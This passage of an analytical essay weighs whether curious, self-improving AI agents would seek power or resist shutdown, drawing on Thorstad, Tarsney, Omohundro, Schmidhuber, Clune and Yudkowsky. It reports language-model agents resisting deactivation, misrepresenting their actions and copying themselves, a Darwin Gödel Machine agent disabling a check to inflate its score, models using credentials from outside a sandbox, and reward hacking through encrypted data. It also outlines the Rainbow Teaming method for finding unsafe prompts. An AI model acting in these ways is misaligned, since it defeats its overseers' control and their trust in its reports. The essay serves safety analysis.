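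In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful to many agents but denies that this shows they would be dangerous. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would actually pursue power, even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

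This objection applies to the 10-bit example. That agent seeks a second computer because learning is all it values. If it also counted harming someone as a loss of 100 bits, it would not hurt anyone to gain 10. So how dangerous curiosity is as a final goal depends heavily on what else the agent values.

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Likewise, counting the possible reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show how often training would produce such goals.

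His other example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' method implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could neutralize agents by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because the states are so alike, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether agents will resist shutdown. A purely curious agent would soon have nothing left to learn in Dreamland. If someone could build a closed world that kept supplying new, learnable puzzles, the agent might stay there willingly.

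Thorstad is less convincing about current language models. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent with tools, and even weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it were trained in a simulation and never on human writing.

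Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney proves that when one position offers all the options of another and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals are, as extra money might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will take at least a small risk to get it.

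Free information fits this pattern, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. So a curious agent has reason to seek information as a means as well as for its own sake. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because it relies on an idealized view of how widely useful they are.

Tarsney also accepts limits on what his result can predict. Most real choices open some options and close others, so we often can't say which choice gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The result predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney defends only the premise that power is useful for most goals, and because he assumes random goals, he doesn't answer Thorstad's point that training doesn't pick goals at random. After both papers, Omohundro's argument still gives a single-minded, far-sighted agent a sound reason to prefer staying on. The papers don't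 show that real training will produce such an agent, or how far it would go.

### What existing systems have done

The most direct evidence about curious agents comes from video games. Turner and colleagues note that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start, where they could already predict what would happen and had little left to learn. This fits Omohundro's reasoning, but the games had no off switch or people for the agents to resist.

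Tests of language-model agents come closer to real shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which models resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and in some cases tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to models pursuing goals while having tools and understanding their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Because the experiments used adversarial situations, they show what models can do under pressure but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

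The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, is closer to open-ended search. It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly selects some as parents, which modify their own code to produce new agents. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not modify the process that chose parents and maintained the archive. In a separate experiment on reducing false reports of tool use, an agent raised its score by disabling the check for them instead of fixing the fault.

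Omohundro discusses a similar failure. If a chess robot's utility function rewards a high number in its record of games won, the robot can raise the number without winning more games. A curious agent might likewise inflate its record of bits saved. The Darwin Gödel Machine result is good evidence that self-modifying agents can exploit a weak measure of success, but it isn't evidence that they resist shutdown or seek resources.

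Anthropic has tested whether its models exceed the limits of a task by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what a program can access. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

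Taking outside credentials is a small case of gaining power, since it lets a model do more than its designers allowed. The drop from 39% to 3.1% suggests the tendency can change, as Omohundro's qualification would lead us to expect. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor Claude learned from a curiosity reward, so both are only indirect evidence about curious agents.

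### Exploring can destroy the explorer

Omohundro expects agents to protect themselves, but exploration can lead them into danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotically optimal agents. In any world that a computer could simulate, these agents are guaranteed to eventually perform as well as possible from whatever position they have reached.

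That guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying everything. However often an action has failed, the agent might be in a world where one more attempt brings maximal reward forever, which it would miss if it stopped trying. So it repeats every course of action endlessly, including those that might destroy it. If each dangerous experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 of them is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

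Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, and a real-world agent in that position would have lost much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that the true world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, but the result holds for all known agents of this kind even without that assumption.

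Two of the three such agents that the paper reviews explore by seeking the actions expected to teach them most, which is close to a curiosity reward. But the theorem depends on the guarantee, so it doesn't cover every curious agent. An agent that weighs the downsides of exploring can decide to stop. In one example, an agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Trying it at the start is worth about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. After a failure at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

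A far-sighted curious agent would make a similar calculation about danger. In the 10-bit example, an experiment that yields 2 extra bits is worth doing as long as the chance of destruction is below 20%. The agent would therefore accept a 19% risk of destruction for a small discovery, even though it would resist a shutdown that gained it nothing. The calculation would include danger to bystanders only if the designer had added it.

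Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee's safety depends on the mentor never doing anything disastrous, and the design gives up the guarantee of finding the best possible strategy.

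### Understanding without an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues go further and propose building AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, without pursuing goals in the world. They intend it to help human scientists, check the proposed actions of other AI systems, and help people build more capable AI safely.

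To keep goals from emerging, they suggest training the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, and limiting it to hypothetical questions so that its answers have less influence on events. In Schmidhuber's design, this would roughly mean keeping the compressor, which finds patterns, and dropping the separate learner, which chooses actions to find more patterns. Without that learner, nothing in the system would gain from more computing power or lose from shutdown.

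The drawbacks are that people would have to decide which experiments to carry out, or at least approve them, and that discovery might be slower. Safety would also depend on how people used the system. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve some goal and connect its answers to a program that carries them out, which would turn it into an agent.

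## Why Schmidhuber discounts the danger and Clune accepts it

Bengio and his colleagues want people to choose, or at least approve, an AI scientist's experiments, while Jürgen Schmidhuber wants AI scientists to invent their own. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a talk to a general audience, he argued that AIs free to set their own goals will become smarter than those that aren't. He expects the freer ones to spread through the universe, where humans can't follow, and sees little reason to fear them. Jeff Clune takes the danger seriously but is building self-improving AI anyway.

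### Schmidhuber's case

Schmidhuber bases his optimism on what a curious AI would want. At the Singularity Summit in 2009, he proposed compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves by learning, as the best goal to give an AI. He expected this goal to motivate science and art, since both involve finding new patterns.

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American's blog network, Schmidhuber expects most curious AIs to leave for the asteroid belt and beyond, because space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. Self-replicating factories there would build more of them. He expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it.

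In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber gave another reason not to expect conflict. He argued that most beings, from politicians to frogs, are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Superintelligent AIs would therefore, in his view, pay attention mostly to each other. He compared this to how people treat ants. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and he noted that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the humans.

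Schmidhuber has also argued that AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins, which include life and human civilization, and so will want to protect life. According to getAbstract's summary of one of his talks, he accepts that AI poses some existential risk but considers older technologies such as the hydrogen bomb a greater present threat.

If nearly everything an AI wants is in space, it gives up very little by leaving Earth alone. Even an AI that didn't love humanity would do so if it valued life on Earth more than the roughly one-billionth of the sun's light that reaches the planet.

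### He expects people to lose control

Schmidhuber does not expect humans to stay in charge. In 2011 he answered emailed questions for *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "Low for the next few months." He thought it highly likely that, within a few decades, an AI would be able to improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days.

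In the same post, he wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". His example is the Gödel machine, his 2003 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite would serve its goal. If somebody publishes a practical version that accepts any goal, he argued, users will give it many different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply. He wrote that the survivors will define which values are good, because only survivors promote their values.

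This doesn't rule out a safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, cites the Gödel machine in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) as an example of how an AI could keep a known goal while becoming more intelligent. He concludes that a good goal might last if designers could specify one. Schmidhuber's point is that other people could still build AIs with other goals.

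One reader of the LessWrong post replied that anyone who found such a recipe shouldn't publish it. Another saw a contradiction between an AI improving within hours and a world of many competing AIs, since the first system to improve that fast might take over before it had rivals. Others answered that the world is large and that an AI without a body could face practical obstacles. Schmidhuber's prediction of many AIs depends on those obstacles slowing the first system enough for other AIs to catch up.

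Schmidhuber's remark about survivors works as a prediction of which values will spread, but not as an argument that those values are good. If AIs killed everyone and later approved of it, their approval would not make it good. Schmidhuber also seems less troubled by human decline than most people who worry about AI. In the Scientific American essay, he writes that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, and adds, "But that's OK." He and his critics therefore disagree partly about what would count as a bad outcome.

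He has not become more confident about control since then. According to the description of a June 2023 interview on the series Machine Learning Street Talk, he considers alignment a worthy goal but sees intrinsic limits to how far anyone can guarantee human values in advanced systems. He mainly denies that losing control will lead to conflict.

### Why indifference may not be safe

The ant comparison shows that a stronger species can coexist with a weaker one that it mostly ignores, but not that the weaker one is safe. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without any ill will towards ants. Ants as a group survive this because they are small, numerous and widespread, but many other species have died out. Clune observes in his essay that humans are causing a mass extinction because we don't know how to get what we want without destroying ecosystems. Most of those species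 needed the same land as we did but never competed with us the way politicians compete with each other.

So agents with different goals can still come into conflict if they need the same things. Omohundro's argument about resources applies even to an AI that cares about nothing on Earth, because it may still have a use for the planet's metal and energy. Schmidhuber himself expects "intense competition" among AIs, which could harm bystanders even if none of the competitors took an interest in them.

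Abundant resources in space would reduce the problem, but AIs would start out on Earth. The agent in the earlier shutdown example discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. It would value an energy supply a billion times larger than Earth's, but 200 steps away, at only about 70% of the value of Earth's supply today, because 0.9^200 is about 0.7 billionths. A more patient agent would value space more highly, but it might still use up Earth's resources to get there faster.

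Even after leaving Earth, an AI that placed no value on life would have no reason to spare the billionth or so of the Sun's light that reaches the planet if taking it took little effort. Schmidhuber expects AIs to "transform the solar system", which includes the Earth. His argument therefore depends on at least some AIs caring a little about us and being strong enough to restrain the rest.

The comparison with the hydrogen bomb doesn't help much either, because it ranks present dangers, whereas Clune and others are mostly warning about systems that don't exist yet. Someone can consistently think that nuclear weapons are the greater threat today and that self-improving AI will be later.

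### Why interest may not protect people

Schmidhuber is also reassured by his expectation that AIs will find life interesting, though his statements on this vary. The Hindu's 2017 interview with him is titled *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, but his ant comparison from the same year suggests that they will mostly ignore us. The two could be reconciled if the interest comes first and then fades. He describes roughly this in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, recorded in December 2018, where he says that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, lose interest once they understand it, and then find other AIs more informative.

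This follows from how compression progress works. Suppose that studying humans saves an agent 100 bits in the first year, and that the saving halves each year after that. By the eleventh year the agent saves less than 0.1 bits, and its curiosity gives it almost no reason to keep studying us, let alone keep us alive.

Schmidhuber could answer that people keep inventing things, so an observer may never finish understanding them. If so, a curious AI would have a lasting reason to keep some people around. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study whether an agent can tell in advance which subjects still have something to teach it. They consider this ability a bottleneck to self-improving AI. They find that past progress can in theory signal future progress, but that this depends heavily on what kinds of things the world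 contains. An agent with this ability could tell whether humanity was still worth studying.

An agent could find people worth studying and still treat them badly, just as biologists dissect mice that interest them. If it were rewarded only for learning, it would choose whichever experiment taught it most, and a painful or fatal one might teach it more than watching people live as they please. It might also keep detailed records of people instead of keeping any of them alive.

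Yudkowsky (2011) explains why leaving something out of an agent's goal doesn't protect it from the agent. The chess computer Deep Blue had no preference about how many pieces stood on black squares, yet its moves kept changing that number, often reducing it. The goal of compression progress likewise doesn't include human welfare, so an agent pursuing it could greatly change human welfare as a side effect.

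### Encrypted data as an endless source of reward

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to Schmidhuber is that humans, science and art might not be the best sources of compression progress. He raised it in the question period after the 2009 talk and retells it in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 lecture published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that an agent could get more reward by building a device that encrypts a simple pattern, shows the agent the result and later reveals the key.

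To see why this scores so well, suppose the device takes a million 1s and encrypts them with a randomly chosen key of 256 bits. The result looks like static, so the agent's compressor has to store all million bits. The device then reveals the key, which brings the history to 1,000,256 bits. Once the agent has worked out how to use the key, it can replace the million bits with the key and a short instruction, of perhaps 100 bits, to encrypt a million 1s with it. The new description takes 356 bits, so

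reward = 1,000,256 − 356 = 999,900 bits

The agent would also have to store the encryption method, but only once. It could then repeat the trick with a new key for nearly the same reward each time, without learning anything of value.

This apparent static has a hidden pattern, unlike the noisy television's, and the device controls when that pattern becomes easy to find. The device can therefore make Schmidhuber's red boxes, each containing a new, easily learned pattern.

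The trick works only on an agent that has limited computing power and doesn't already know the key. An agent with unlimited power could try every key and find the pattern immediately, so it would gain nothing when the device revealed the pattern. But Schmidhuber designed his theory for learners with limited computing power, which include any real machine. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) raised a related caveat about data that only look random.

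A designer might respond by giving no reward for encrypted data. In his lecture, Yudkowsky explains why such patches tend to fail as an AI becomes more capable. In his example, an AI is trying to maximize smiles. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it looks for a way to make people's brains produce natural opiates instead. A curious agent that could no longer earn reward from encryption might find another process that hides a simple pattern and reveals it later.

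The objection seriously weakens the claim that compression progress would reliably lead to science, art and an interest in people. It does less to show that the agent would be dangerous, since an agent that sat in a room decrypting 1s would be useless but harmless. The agent would become dangerous if it could get more reward by running more devices, because it would then have a reason to acquire computers and energy, and people would no longer be an especially good source of reward.

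### Learning without curiosity

Schmidhuber also assumes that the most capable AIs will be curious. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that any capable AI would need to investigate things it doesn't understand, but argue that it could do so by calculating the value of information, which means estimating how much a discovery would help with its other goals.

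In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground just to find out what is underneath. If digging takes 1 unit of effort and has a 2% chance of turning up something worth 100, the expected gain is 2, which exceeds the effort, so an AI that took no pleasure in discovery would dig too. It could also learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, including those whose benefits are hard to foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chess, where a player can protect pawns because it helps to win, without being fond of them.

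This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects every intelligent machine to love discovery. It applies less directly to Schmidhuber, who builds in curiosity to save computing time, a reason that weakens as machines become more capable.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. Whether it would depends on its other goals. If learning were its only final goal, it would have reason to protect that goal, as Omohundro's argument implies. An AI that also had other goals might drop its curiosity if useless puzzles kept distracting it from them.

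Schmidhuber expects the AIs that are best at surviving and multiplying to become dominant. If calculating the value of information works better than curiosity, the dominant AIs may not be the curious ones, and his reasons for expecting them to protect life would not apply. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is likely but not certain, and accept that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans do.

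### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

In his 2026 essay on why he works on self-improving AI, Clune writes that the risks are tremendous and that he has lost sleep over them. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that called for humanity to manage extreme AI risks. He still argues for going ahead because he thinks the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks, somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, and open-ended methods can help make AI safer. His argument does not rely on AIs finding us interesting.

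He writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, provide abundant resources without further damage to the planet, and give everyone an excellent education almost for free. People are dying now of diseases that such an AI might cure, so delaying it could mean more deaths.

But Clune gives no probabilities, and even if the benefits outweigh the risks, that wouldn't settle whether to build the technology now. Suppose success is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −10. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, building has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45, so the benefits outweigh the risks. Now suppose a slower approach halves the chance of catastrophe but loses a tenth of the benefit through delay. Its expected value is about 0.88 − 0.25, or 0.63. With these invented numbers, both approaches are better than doing nothing, but the slower one is best. Clune compares the benefits with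 the risks, but he doesn't compare his approach with a slower or more limited one.

In 2019, Clune asked whether the possible suffering of simulated agents was a reason to ban AI-generating algorithms. In his 2026 essay, he gives relieving suffering on Earth as a reason to build them, but he does not discuss whether simulated agents might suffer.

Clune offers no evidence in the essay for his claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. Several companies are already trying to build it, which makes success more likely but doesn't show that nothing could stop or delay them. Schmidhuber at least describes a mechanism, in which somebody publishes a recipe and others use it. Researchers have some influence over whether either prediction comes true. If every careful researcher joins the effort because self-improving AI seems inevitable, their work makes it more likely.

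The claim that self-improving AI is inevitable also weakens Clune's first reason for building it, because the cures would then arrive whatever he does. The case for his work then depends on the difference it makes. It might make the technology safer or bring the benefits sooner, but it could also speed up a race and leave less time for safety research. Recursive Superintelligence, the company he co-founded, is one of the competitors.

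### Using open-ended search to find faults

The third reason is the easiest to check, because the methods already exist. One of Clune's examples is Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024 to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It adapts MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best solution it has found of each kind. A search for only the single most effective prompt might keep finding versions of the same trick.

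The kinds of prompt form a grid. One side lists types of risk, such as help with a crime, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen square. The model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the square. If the new answer is less safe, the new prompt replaces the old one. Over many rounds the grid fills with varied attacks, and developers can then train the model to respond safely to them.

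This supports Clune's claim that open-ended search can help with safety. The search finds attacks that its designers might not have thought of, in the form of prompts that people can read. It is also a fairly contained use of open-endedness, since people choose the risks and styles in advance and the search finds prompts for each combination. It could miss a failure that belongs to none of the listed risks or that the judge doesn't recognize. Training against known attacks may also leave similar ones open, which is the problem Yudkowsky describes with patches.

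Rainbow Teaming works on language models that others have already built, so researchers could use and improve it without building an AI that improves itself. It is therefore a good argument for research on open-ended search, but a much weaker one for self-improving AI, because each new version would need testing again and might have abilities that no one had thought to test for. Clune writes that Recursive will prioritize safety and expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he does not name a test result that would make the company stop.
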